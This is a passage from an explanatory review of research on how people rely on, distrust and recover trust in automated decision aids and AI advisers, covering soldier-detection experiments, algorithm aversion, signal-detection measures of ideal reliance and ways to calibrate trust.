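The researchers acknowledged that the evidence for this was indirect, because they were comparing separate experiments with similar procedures. The explanation also has a gap. Students in the aid-first experiments saw the detector's judgement on every slide too, so an "absent" for a soldier in plain view should have been just as obvious to them. The explanation works only if getting the detector's answer first made them less critical of it. Each slide also disappeared so quickly that the advice could not have replaced much searching. It could mainly have saved students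 the trouble of weighing what they had glimpsed.

Other research is mixed on whether order matters. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) cites a 2006 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether its advice came before or after the image. That counts against the idea that early advice stops people from looking, but it doesn't show what happens when the advice comes after they have answered. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, the summaries influenced people most when they came first and were negative. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion.

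*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier findings that people are less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI after deciding for themselves. However, its own experiment did not show this protection when the AI explained why its choice was better than theirs. Answering first may make people harder to persuade, but a persuasive enough argument can still mislead them.

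### What the two error rates measure

A student who always follows a detector that is right 90 percent of the time errs on exactly the slides where the detector is wrong. The researchers' measure therefore gives her 100 percent misuse and no disuse, even though she errs on only 10 percent of all slides. If she can't do better with her own eyes, she is not relying on the detector too much.

A student who ignores the detector should have the same error rate on the slides it gets right as on the slides it gets wrong, provided the two sets are equally hard. Any reliance on the detector raises her error rate where it is wrong and lowers it where it is right. The gap between the rates therefore shows that she relies on the detector, but not that she relies on it too much.

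A simple model shows how much reliance the figures imply. Suppose a student working alone errs on a fraction *u* of the slides, independently of the detector. When they disagree, she gives way to it a fraction *s* of the time. Her error rates are then:

- when the detector is wrong: *u* + *s*(1 − *u*)
- when the detector is right: *u*(1 − *s*)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves *s*, so the gap between 27 and 13 percent implies that students deferred to the aid in 14 percent of disagreements. The same figures imply that they would have erred on about 15 percent of slides without the aid.

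The table applies these pooled rates to the best and worst detectors. It is only an illustration, because the rates may have differed somewhat between the groups.

| | Errors when detector is wrong | Errors when detector is right | All errors, 90% detector | All errors, 60% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore the detector** | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Pooled rates from the experiment** | 27% | 13% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
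| **Always follow the detector** | 100% | 0% | 10% | 40% |

With the 90 percent detector, students would have made errors 14.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if they had always followed it. That is disuse, although it counts as misuse under the measure. With the 60 percent detector, they would have made errors 18.6 percent of the time. That is far less than the 40 percent if they had always followed it, but more than the 15 percent if they had ignored it, so here they did rely on it too much.

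In this model, the better detector is right in 62 percent of its disagreements with the student, and the worse one in 21 percent. A student who gives way one time in seven therefore relies too little on the better detector and too much on the worse one. If students did treat all three detectors alike, their main problem was failing to adjust to the detector's quality.

The same model can explain the 2002 result. Rates of 37 and 15 percent imply that participants gave way to the aid in 22 percent of disagreements and would have erred on about 19 percent of slides alone. People who give way at random do worse when the aid is less accurate than they are, so an aid that was right on fewer than about 81 percent of slides would have made these participants less accurate.

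The gap could also overstate reliance. If the detector tended to fail on slides that were hard for people too, students would have made more errors on those slides even if they had ignored it. Comparing their errors with those of unaided students on the same slides would correct for this.

This flaw is common in research on AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the adviser is expected to do better than the person. If a student makes an error by following a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, the reliance is inappropriate by the first standard but appropriate by the second.

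*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) still grades reliance by outcome, counting it as appropriate when people follow correct advice or override wrong advice. The average score rose from 61.8 percent when participants saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. It rose because participants followed the AI more often, as they became no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The AI was right on 75 percent of trials, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75 percent, more than the average in any condition.

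The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that in combat identification, researchers should measure reliance on a "friendly" signal separately from reliance on an "unknown" one, because the two provide different information. A gunner could rely on "friendly" the right amount and still rely far too much on "unknown", and a single reliance rate for each person would hide this.

### Comparing people with ideal use

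A sounder method is to calculate how well a person and an aid could do together, then measure how far short of that they fall. Bartlett and McCarley did this with 113 people across three experiments. Each person judged whether blue or orange was the dominant colour in images made of tiny dots of both colours. The dominant colour made up about 52 percent of each image. Participants were told the images were samples of a mineral that geologists had to sort.

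Participants knew that the automated aid was right 93 percent of the time. In this aid-first procedure, they saw its judgement for a second before the image appeared. After each answer, they learned whether they had been correct.

People working alone were right on about 84 percent of the images. With the aid, they were right on 90 percent, but they would have been right on 93 percent if they had copied it every time. Seeing the advice first had not made them rely on it too much.

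The researchers measured performance by *d′*, which is zero for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of image apart and rises as they get better at it. The aid had a *d′* of 3. The participants' average results correspond to about 2.0 alone and 2.6 with the aid. Bartlett and McCarley then calculated how well each participant would have done using each of seven ways to combine their own judgement with the aid's.

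| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted *d′* minus actual *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal weighting** | Averages their own evidence with the aid's, giving the better judge more weight | +1.00 |
| **Uniform weighting** | Averages the two equally | +0.92 |
| **Optimal threshold** | Demands stronger evidence to contradict the aid than to agree with it | +0.69 |
| **Either is enough** | Answers "orange" if either of them thinks so | +0.46 |
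| **Best decides** | Leaves every decision to whichever is better | +0.29 |
| **Probability matching** | Defers to the aid on a random 93 percent of trials | +0.11 |
| **Coin flip** | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Only the coin flip would clearly have done worse than people did. Probability matching came closest to their overall performance, but the researchers doubted that people were using it, because people leaned towards the aid's judgement much less than they would have if they were.

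The optimal threshold is the best strategy when an aid gives only a one-word judgement, as the contrast detector did. If an aid that is right 93 percent of the time gives the answer "orange" and the two colours are equally common, the odds are about 13 to 1 that it is right. People should contradict it only when their own impression favours blue by more than 13 to 1. The participants' average thresholds suggest that they contradicted it at roughly 3 to 1, which would suit an aid that is right about 75 percent of the time. Students in the baggage experiment underestimated their better system by a similar amount.

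*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a more recent study, gives the formulas for ideal use. They show that the two error rates can be misleading. A student who errs on 15 percent of slides when working alone, and who makes ideal use of a 90 percent detector, would err on about 51 percent of the slides where it is wrong and 2 percent of those where it is right. Overall, she would err on only 7 percent of slides, fewer than she or the detector would alone. But by the measure used in 2001, she would look much more prone to misuse than the actual students did.

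In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could have used this to decide when to defer, but they did no better than those who saw only the colour. Earning and losing points for their answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the numbers to save effort. If so, trying to save effort can lead to disuse as well as misuse.

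Later studies varied the aid's accuracy, as Dzindolet and colleagues had done. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. People made nearly ideal use of the 60 percent aid, though it did not improve their performance. The better aids did improve it, but people's use of them fell much further short of ideal. People tended to give every aid too little weight, and this was close to ideal for the 60 percent aid only because a poor aid should be given little weight.

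*Leaving money on the table* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 127 people. Their use of the aid fell furthest short of ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when it could have helped them most. People apparently increased their reliance too little as the aid got better, which would also explain why its accuracy seemed to matter so little in the 2001 experiment.

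The abstract dot task is very different from spotting camouflaged soldiers, but people fell even further short of ideal use in a more realistic task, as reported in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022). McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together, so difficulty in combining two opinions is not the whole explanation either.

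None of this rules out automation bias. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) compared several accounts of what people do and found that a mixture fitted best. On some trials people adjusted their threshold in the aid's direction, but by too little, and on others they deferred to it. Automation bias would lead people to defer like this, without weighing the evidence. The same person can accept the aid's answer unthinkingly on one slide, wrongly overrule it on the next, and still rely on it too little overall.

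*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these problems by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Some of their losses come from following the aid too often or too seldom, and the rest come from following it on the wrong occasions. A student who defers to the detector as often as she should can still lose if she defers on slides where her own answer was right.

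### Two hundred decisions or one

The aid-first and aid-after experiments differed both in when students saw the detector's judgement and in how the researchers measured reliance. They measured it slide by slide in the aid-first experiments, but only by the payment choice at the end in the aid-after experiments.

A student could show both misuse and disuse without changing her mind about the detector. If she defers to it in one disagreement out of seven, she still prefers her own judgement in the other six. The researchers would classify her as prone to misuse, because she errs more often when the detector is wrong. If they then made her choose between her full set of answers and the detector's, she would probably choose her own, which they would classify as disuse.

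The experiments also differed in which mistakes students could make. In the payment experiments with a superior aid, students could not rely on the detector too much, because it was always the better choice. In the 2001 experiment, if students could get about 85 percent of the slides right alone, they were more accurate than both the 75 and 60 percent detectors. In that case, two of the three groups had far more opportunity to rely on the detector too much than too little.

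Timing may still matter. To test this, researchers would have to keep the detector and the type of decision the same and change only when the detector's judgement appears. For example, they could offer the payment choice to students who had used the aid-first procedure. Comparing the 2001 experiment with the payment experiments cannot show how much of the difference between them is due to automation bias.

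### Disagreeing with an aid that is always right

An experiment attributed to Batka and colleagues (2003) seems to show much more extreme disuse, an 87 percent rate of disagreement with an aid that was always correct. The aid was never wrong, so every disagreement was an error and misuse was impossible.

The figure is hard to believe if it refers to individual trials. On a task with two possible answers, people who disagreed with a perfect aid 87 percent of the time would be right only 13 percent of the time. Guessing would make them right about half the time. To do so much worse than guessing, they would have to see where the soldiers were and give the opposite answer, or deliberately reverse the aid's answers.

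The figure would be less surprising if it were the share of people who overruled the aid at least once. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of overruling it on each of 200 slides, about 87 percent of people would overrule it at least once, even though they would follow it 99 percent of the time on average.

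## Do later experiments find the same loss of trust, and does it last?

One group of collaborating researchers ran all of the soldier-slide experiments, mostly with students from one university. None of the independent experiments described below repeats the original procedure with the same slides and payment choice. They can show whether people also lose trust in other aids, but not whether another laboratory would find that 67 or 81 percent of students refuse the detector.

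### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) offers the closest parallel to the payment choice. Participants acted as admissions officers for a business school and forecast how highly each student had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

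The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before choosing, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, another saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, and a third saw both sets of results. The fourth group went straight to the choice.

The researchers ran five studies with 2,367 people. Four of the studies varied what people saw, and in all four, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen both the model's and the human's results, although the model had usually done better. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. The researchers used the term *algorithm aversion* for the preference for a human over a better algorithm.

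Two of the studies used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the first, with 410 people, those who had seen the model outperform people were less likely to choose it than those who had not seen its results, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Some similar earlier studies had also given weaker results, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found a clear difference (*p* = 0.002).

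The effect was not always large. In the repeat, the researchers looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Of those who had not seen the model perform, 63 percent chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had seen it perform and make errors.

Participants in the first admissions study also estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The average bonuses show how often each forecaster actually did so.

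| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 47% | 37% |
| **Their own results** | 48% | 27% |
| **The model's results** | 28% | 33% |
| **Both** | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual rate** | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen the model's results judged its performance more accurately but were less likely to make the better choice. Those who saw only the model's results lowered their estimate of its performance to 28 percent but still estimated their own at 33 percent, because they had not seen their own mistakes. So trust in an aid can become better calibrated while reliance on it gets worse.

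People who saw both sets of results still rated the model higher on average, yet most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. They resemble the students who refused the detector after hearing both error totals. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, and many may have rated themselves above the model even though its average rating was higher.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had a reason to rely on themselves that the students did not. Their bonus depended on future forecasts, so they could hope to improve, and participants in the later studies thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. The students' coupons depended on slides they had already judged, so improving could not help them.

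People's confidence in themselves also affected whether they chose the model. Fewer people chose it when the researchers set a much easier target, paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. Participants given this target were no less confident in the model than other participants, but they were more confident in themselves. This fits the idea of perceived utility, in which people compare the aid with their own ability.

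In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. People who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own work cannot be the only reason people avoid the model. On a five-point scale, people who had seen the model's results had about 0.4 points less confidence in it than people who had not. The equivalent difference for the stranger was about 0.2 points, even though the stranger made larger errors, so people seemed to judge the model more harshly.

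### Do people forgive a human adviser more readily?

Several researchers have compared people's reactions to bad advice from a human and from a machine. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) reports three studies that measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards an adviser's. People were generally less happy to receive advice from automated advisers than from human ones, and thought it was of lower quality. They also judged automated advisers more harshly after bad advice, and still more harshly if the adviser had replaced a human.

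The effect of replacement matters for equipment that takes over part of a person's job. A soldier who used to get target reports from a human observer may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a student who has never had any other help. People may also follow advice they dislike, as Prahl's title for the third study, "Utilized but Despised", suggests.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found the opposite in a search-and-rescue simulation. Participants looked for signs of terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs in video from ground vehicles searching an office building. They worked with two teammates at once, and Ross varied whether participants believed the teammates were humans or robots. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a supposed human teammate than with a supposed robot that had made the same error.

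This may have been sensible, because an obvious error is stronger evidence of general inability in a person than in a machine. Ross's participants also adjusted how much they trusted and relied on each teammate to fit that teammate's actual reliability, although an unreliable teammate affected how they saw the other.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) found no clear difference between how people responded to human and machine advice. In the study, 87 people in the United Kingdom forecast a river's water level ten times to decide how high to stack sandbags. After each first forecast, they saw advice from either an "algorithm" or an "expert" and could change their answer. The advice was the same under both labels. The first advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30 percent of their starting money.

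The researchers measured the weight people gave the advice, meaning how far they moved from their first forecast towards the adviser's. Someone who first forecasts 200 centimetres, hears 300 and settles on 240 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. After the bad advice, the weight given to the algorithm did not fall significantly more than the weight given to the expert. With about 40 people in each group, though, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast, so they had evidence that the bad advice was unusual.

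In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues described earlier, obvious failures also damaged trust in machines no more than trust in a human expert. People lose some trust in an adviser after seeing it fail, but it is much less certain that they lose more trust in a machine than in a person. The perfect automation schema is meant to explain why people are especially hard on machines, so it depends on the second claim.

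Differences between people may account for some of the disagreement. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (2021) reports an experiment with human and algorithmic fund managers in which roughly equal numbers of people leaned towards and away from the algorithms. People who expected more of the algorithms gave less weight to the algorithms' errors. A group's average could therefore lean either towards or away from algorithms, depending on who took part.

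Researchers also define "algorithm aversion" in different ways. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some apply the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any basic dislike of algorithms. Someone who dislikes an algorithm but follows it is averse only under the broader definition. The payment choice fits the narrower definition when students know that the detector made fewer errors.

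### Does trust return when the aid improves?

The soldier-detection experiments could not show whether trust recovers, because the detector did not improve and students made only one payment choice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), using an aid whose accuracy changed over 300 trials. Participants did a colour-judging task much like Bartlett and McCarley's and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials. Nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

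For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten points, with 50 trials at each level. For 45 others, it fell from 100 to 50 percent. Trust fell after a delay in the group whose aid got worse. It also fell in the group whose aid improved, even though that aid ended up perfect.

The researchers then tested 49 new people with an aid whose accuracy rose from 70 to 100 percent over the first four blocks of 50 trials and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. The earlier group, whose aid started at 50 percent, had seen the same four levels of accuracy in its last four blocks but did not regain trust. The main difference was that this group had first completed 100 trials in which the aid was right only 50 or 60 percent of the time.

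Those early trials may have convinced people that the aid was useless. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two starting levels, and the group that started at 50 percent was further into a long, repetitive task when its aid became good. The group that started at 70 percent also trusted its aid less in the first block than the other group did, even though its aid was better.

Participants would have found it hard to recognise a perfect aid. Suppose a participant working alone is right on 70 percent of images, and her errors are independent of the aid's. In a block of 50 trials, she will disagree about 25 times with an aid that is right half the time and about 15 times with a perfect one. She could notice that disagreements have become rarer, but if she blames the aid for all of them, a perfect aid will still seem to be wrong on 30 percent of images.

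Trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that these people felt better able to assess the aid. Without feedback, participants can check the aid only against their own judgement, which will mislead anyone who is more confident than accurate.

The changes in trust did not match the changes in performance. People whose aid improved from 50 percent became more accurate even as they reported less trust. They may not have relied on it more, because someone who defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements will do better as it improves. People who started with a 70 percent aid came to trust it more, but were right only 80 to 85 percent of the time throughout. In the blocks where the aid was perfect, every mistake they made was a disagreement with it, so they must have overruled it on 15 to 20 percent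 of trials.

### Recovery after a single error

Leffrang and colleagues' river experiment tested the effect of a long run of poor advice, which is a harder test than one mistake. When the algorithm's advice was good again, people gradually gave it more weight. Between the second and tenth forecasts, the weight rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, the opposite of what we would expect if errors caused a lasting loss of trust in machines. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the comparison included only 76 people and one of the two analyses was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

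Trust fell after a single error and then recovered in Han and Ko's (2025) financial experiment, *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*. The 294 Korean participants received investment advice in three rounds and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Some received advice in the second round that turned out badly, which lowered their trust by nearly one point compared with people whose advice stayed accurate.

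By the third round, trust among people who saw the error was back to at least its starting level. Among those who got no explanation of the error, it rose from 4.55 in the first round to 4.73 in the third, though that rise could have been due to chance. An explanation helped trust recover. But trust also rose among people who never saw an error, from 4.60 to 4.88, so part of the rise probably came from growing used to the adviser or the task. Participants may also have forgiven the error easily because a fund can lose money even after sensible advice, whereas overlooking a soldier in plain view is clearly the aid's mistake.

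Physical evidence of success may also help trust recover. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (2025) reports that once a wearable robot for holding objects behaved normally again, people trusted it as much as they had before its errors and went back to letting it lead. They could tell at once whether it was working, because it either held an object or dropped it.

In 2019, however, the Army Research Laboratory reported that people who saw a robot make one error rated it as less reliable afterwards. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI's advice was good, then contained errors, then was good again. People's performance with the AI and their reported reliance on it recovered, but their reported trust did not. People may go back to using an aid while still feeling wary of it, so a trust questionnaire alone could overstate how long they rely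 on it less.

Experience may also make each new error matter less. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (2026), pharmacists' trust changed by smaller and smaller amounts as they saw more of the AI's correct and incorrect answers. Ordinary updating predicts this, because one more answer adds less to a long record. But a long record does not always prevent a sharp loss of trust. The engineering students who ran the simulated life support system lost trust sharply when an error followed 20 correct diagnoses.

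Recovery could also depend on the particular cases. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which trust declined over one series of medical cases but stayed fairly stable over another. The clinicians also gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones before learning which were wrong. They evidently noticed something implausible in the wrong recommendations, just as students could recognise some of the detector's errors without feedback.

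People may not lose any trust when they cannot recognise errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed factual claims with AI advisers over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted how much they relied on the advice to match its quality only when they were told the correct answers. Without those answers, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

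Feedback could also help a good aid regain trust. People saw the outcomes in the river and financial experiments, and trust or reliance recovered in both. Rittenberg and colleagues gave no feedback, and trust did not recover from the poor start. But their aid made about 25 errors in its first 50 trials instead of a single error, so feedback may not explain the difference. Testing the effect of feedback would require keeping the number of errors the same with and without it.

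These experiments usually measured recovery within a short session. Han and Ko's participants finished in 15 to 20 minutes. Lee and Moray's experiment is a partial exception, because people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Their trust fell when faults occurred and recovered soon afterwards. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a review, says that research on the timing of errors is limited and its findings contradictory. It calls for studies of how trust changes over longer periods.

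### Would soldiers react like students?

The students worked in a single session, for small stakes, with a simulated detector. Soldiers may use the same equipment for months, under orders, and could die if they or their comrades make a mistake. With experience, they could also learn where the equipment fails, perhaps in fog or thick vegetation, and ignore it there while relying on it elsewhere. We can't tell from these differences whether soldiers would rely on a good aid more or less than students do.

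*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested aircraft identification, the most similar military task here. The experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

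On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These rates include trials when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. This suggests cadets are less prone to misuse. Their training might be the reason, but they also differed from the public in other ways, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

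Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice on 44.4 percent of trials and the public on 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate disuse. The researchers analysed 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy trials on which cadets should have received AI advice, so the count seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

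The experiment did not test whether trust falls after an error. Kox's drone study with members of the armed forces comes closer to testing this, but it measured trust, not reliance.

Experienced soldiers may rely on themselves even more than students do. *Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of special operations forces with 126 undergraduates on a simulated route-planning task. An automated tool and a human adviser recommended different routes, and participants could follow either one or take a third route. A larger share of the soldiers took the third route. They also saw less risk in the situation and reported a lower workload. The soldiers were 38 years old on average and the students were 19, so military experience may not be the only reason for these differences. Someone with convoy experience also has more to go on when choosing a route than someone looking for a camouflaged soldier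 has in a glimpse of a hillside.

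## How can trust be matched to how good the aid is?

Restoring a student's confidence in the detector raises her score only if the detector is accurate enough to justify it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. Trust seems fairly easy to increase without making a system's advice more accurate. In research they reviewed, people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its images looked more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

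### Telling good aids from bad ones

Trust can be right on average and still be useless for deciding when to rely on an aid. Suppose a student assumes that every detector makes 50 errors in 200 slides. If half of the detectors she meets make 20 errors and half make 80, her assumption is correct on average. But she makes 40 errors herself, so she will refuse every detector, including those that would have halved her errors.

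She lacks *resolution*, Lee and See's term for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. In the baggage-screening experiment described earlier, two systems differed by 19 points, but students' estimates of them differed by only about nine. Participants in the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues showed much better resolution. They rated their trust in the aid that was right 90 percent of the time 25 points higher than their trust in the one that was right 70 percent of the time. Those participants learned the correct answer after every trial, which may explain their better resolution, but the tasks were also very different, and a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy.

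Trust also needs *specificity*, meaning that it applies to a particular part of a machine or a particular situation. A student with specific trust might rely on the detector in open grass but not among trees. People can do this to some extent. Lee and See cite two process-control experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent controllers.

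A good remedy should make people rely more on an aid that is better than they are and less on one that is worse. If the same aid is better in some situations and worse in others, their reliance should change with the situation. Explaining why the detector might err failed this test in the 2003 study because it raised reliance on both better and worse aids.

### When a general rise in reliance pays

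A remedy that fails the test can still do some good if most aids are superior. For example, a student might make 40 errors in 200 slides, a superior aid 20 and an inferior aid 80. If a message persuades 30 more students in every 100 to rely on the aid for every answer, each of the 30 avoids 20 errors with the superior aid, an average of six per student across the whole group. With the inferior aid, each of them makes 40 more errors, an average of 12 per student across the group. The message therefore reduces errors overall only if more than two thirds of the aids are superior.

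The size of the rise does not affect this threshold as long as it is the same for both aids, because a more persuasive message increases the benefit and the harm by the same proportion. A difference between the two responses lowers the threshold.

| Change in reliance on superior aid | Change in reliance on inferior aid | Average effect with superior aid | Average effect with inferior aid | Share of aids that must be superior |
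|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+30 points** | +30 points | 6 fewer errors | 12 more errors | More than 67% |
| **+30 points** | +15 points | 6 fewer errors | 6 more errors | More than 50% |
| **+30 points** | None | 6 fewer errors | No change | Any above zero |
| **+30 points** | −30 points | 6 fewer errors | 12 fewer errors | Any |

An army that tests its equipment and discards poor models might be confident that more than two thirds of its aids are superior. But that share also depends on who uses them, because an aid that is superior for a novice can be inferior for an expert.

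### Lowering expectations before first use

If people lose trust because an aid falls short of their expectations, designers could tell them to expect less, but a vague warning seems to do little. The students in the 2002 experiment knew their detector was not perfect but still predicted only about 14 errors in 200 slides. Expecting too little may not help either. In the collision-warning experiment by Mayer and colleagues, only people with neutral expectations began to adapt to the kind of error the system made.

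More precise information may work better. Lee and See describe an experiment in which pilots used a display that predicted the paths of aircraft. Knowing that the predictions were only partly reliable helped the pilots divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data. Lee and See also cite Riley's 1994 finding that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

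In three experiments with students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, most participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, with help from an algorithm they knew was right 70 percent of the time. Without help, the students were right more than 90 percent of the time on easy images but just over half the time on hard ones, so they needed the algorithm only for the hard ones.

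In two of the experiments, students saw the algorithm's answer only if they asked for it. Seventy-three of them asked at least once about an easy image during the first 20 trials, when they could see for themselves whether the answer was right. Many of those who saw only wrong answers for these easy images still went on to use the algorithm for hard ones. The researchers think the stated accuracy had prepared them for mistakes. This is plausible, but every student knew the figure, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. Most had also seen the algorithm's answers for only a few easy images.

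Lowering expectations can also cause errors by making people rely too little on a good aid. A warning that cut reliance by 30 points for every aid would reverse the first row of the table, saving 12 errors with the inferior aid and adding six with the superior one. It would reduce errors overall only if fewer than two thirds of the aids were superior. The underuse might also last, because people who don't use an aid may never find out that it is good. Giving people each aid's exact error rate avoids this problem because the warning then differs by aid, but someone has to measure the rate first.

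### Showing both error counts

A student who sees that she made 40 errors and the detector made 20 has all the information she needs for the payment choice. If the detector had made 80 errors, seeing the two totals would give her a reason to refuse it, which a general explanation would not.

Dzindolet and colleagues report that giving this feedback in more than one form reduced disuse in the soldier-detection task, but much of it remained.

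The Sydney experiments' results on feedback were no more encouraging. In the second experiment, half of the 162 students saw a summary of their scores on easy and hard images after every 80 trials, which they could compare with the algorithm's known score of 70 percent. Overall, these students asked for the algorithm's answer about as often as the rest. Among students who had practised on hard images beforehand, those with summaries asked on 27 percent of trials and those without on 21 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who had not practised on hard images, the summaries apparently reduced requests from 24 to 15 percent of trials. The researchers suggest that this group may have used the scores to follow their progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

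In the third experiment, the summaries gave the algorithm's score next to the student's. The 65 students asked for the algorithm's answer on about half of the hard images and were right on 64 percent of those images, up from 52 percent in training, when they had no help. Always following the algorithm would have brought them to about 70 percent, so they got roughly two thirds of the possible gain. Because every student saw both scores, the experiment cannot show how much the comparison contributed.

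Feedback can even make people less willing to follow good advice. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, participants used students' report cards to judge who was on the honours roll, with a simple rule to help them that was right 70 percent of the time. Most departed from the rule and did worse than if they had always followed it, and they departed from it more when they received feedback. They may have seen each failure of the rule as a chance to beat it. A running total might be safer than feedback after every decision, although both reduced disuse in the soldier-detection task.

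Recent experiments with AI advisers suggest that feedback improves resolution, but only up to a point. In the 2026 experiments on factual claims described earlier, people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice only if they learned the correct answers. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people saw a tool's first ten attempts and bid to use it. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, each use would earn 45 cents on average after one failure and 25 cents after five, but the average bids were 27 and 21 cents. Bids therefore differed by only six cents when the value differed by 20, and people undervalued the best tool most.

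Some caution was reasonable because ten diagrams are a small sample. But a person who updated in the ordinary way would have changed her opinion so little only if her earlier opinion carried as much weight as about 23 diagrams. Few participants are likely to have had that much relevant experience.

The main drawback of side-by-side counts is that somebody has to know the right answers. Knowing them is easy with slides and possible on a training range, but much harder in combat, where nobody may ever find out whether a soldier was behind a tree. Counts from one place may also mislead people in another. A detector that made 20 errors on the grassland of Fort Sill might make 60 in a forest.

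### Hiding the aid's individual answers

In the 2003 article, hiding the aid's decisions led to appropriate reliance only when students also received continuous feedback.

The drawback of hiding the aid's answers is that nobody can catch its mistakes. In the earlier example with 100 easy and 100 hard slides, a student who sees the detector's answers can get down to 12 errors by using them only on the hard slides. If she can't see them, she has to accept or reject them all, so she can't do better than the detector's 20 errors.

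Hiding the detector's answers could still be worthwhile if seeing its mistakes would make many students reject it. Suppose a fraction *q* of students would reject it after seeing its errors and make 42 errors on their own, while the rest would use it perfectly and make 12. The average would be 12 + 30*q* errors. If all students would accept the detector when its answers were hidden, hiding them would be better whenever *q* exceeded 8/30, or about 27 percent. Some students would refuse the detector even then, which raises this threshold, and few would use visible answers perfectly, which lowers it.

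Hiding an aid's answers also makes it harder to notice that the aid has changed. Lee and See point out that operators who switch to manual control can no longer see what the automation would have done, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover when the automation improves. A gunner who saw only last month's totals also could not tell that a damaged sensor had started to fail.

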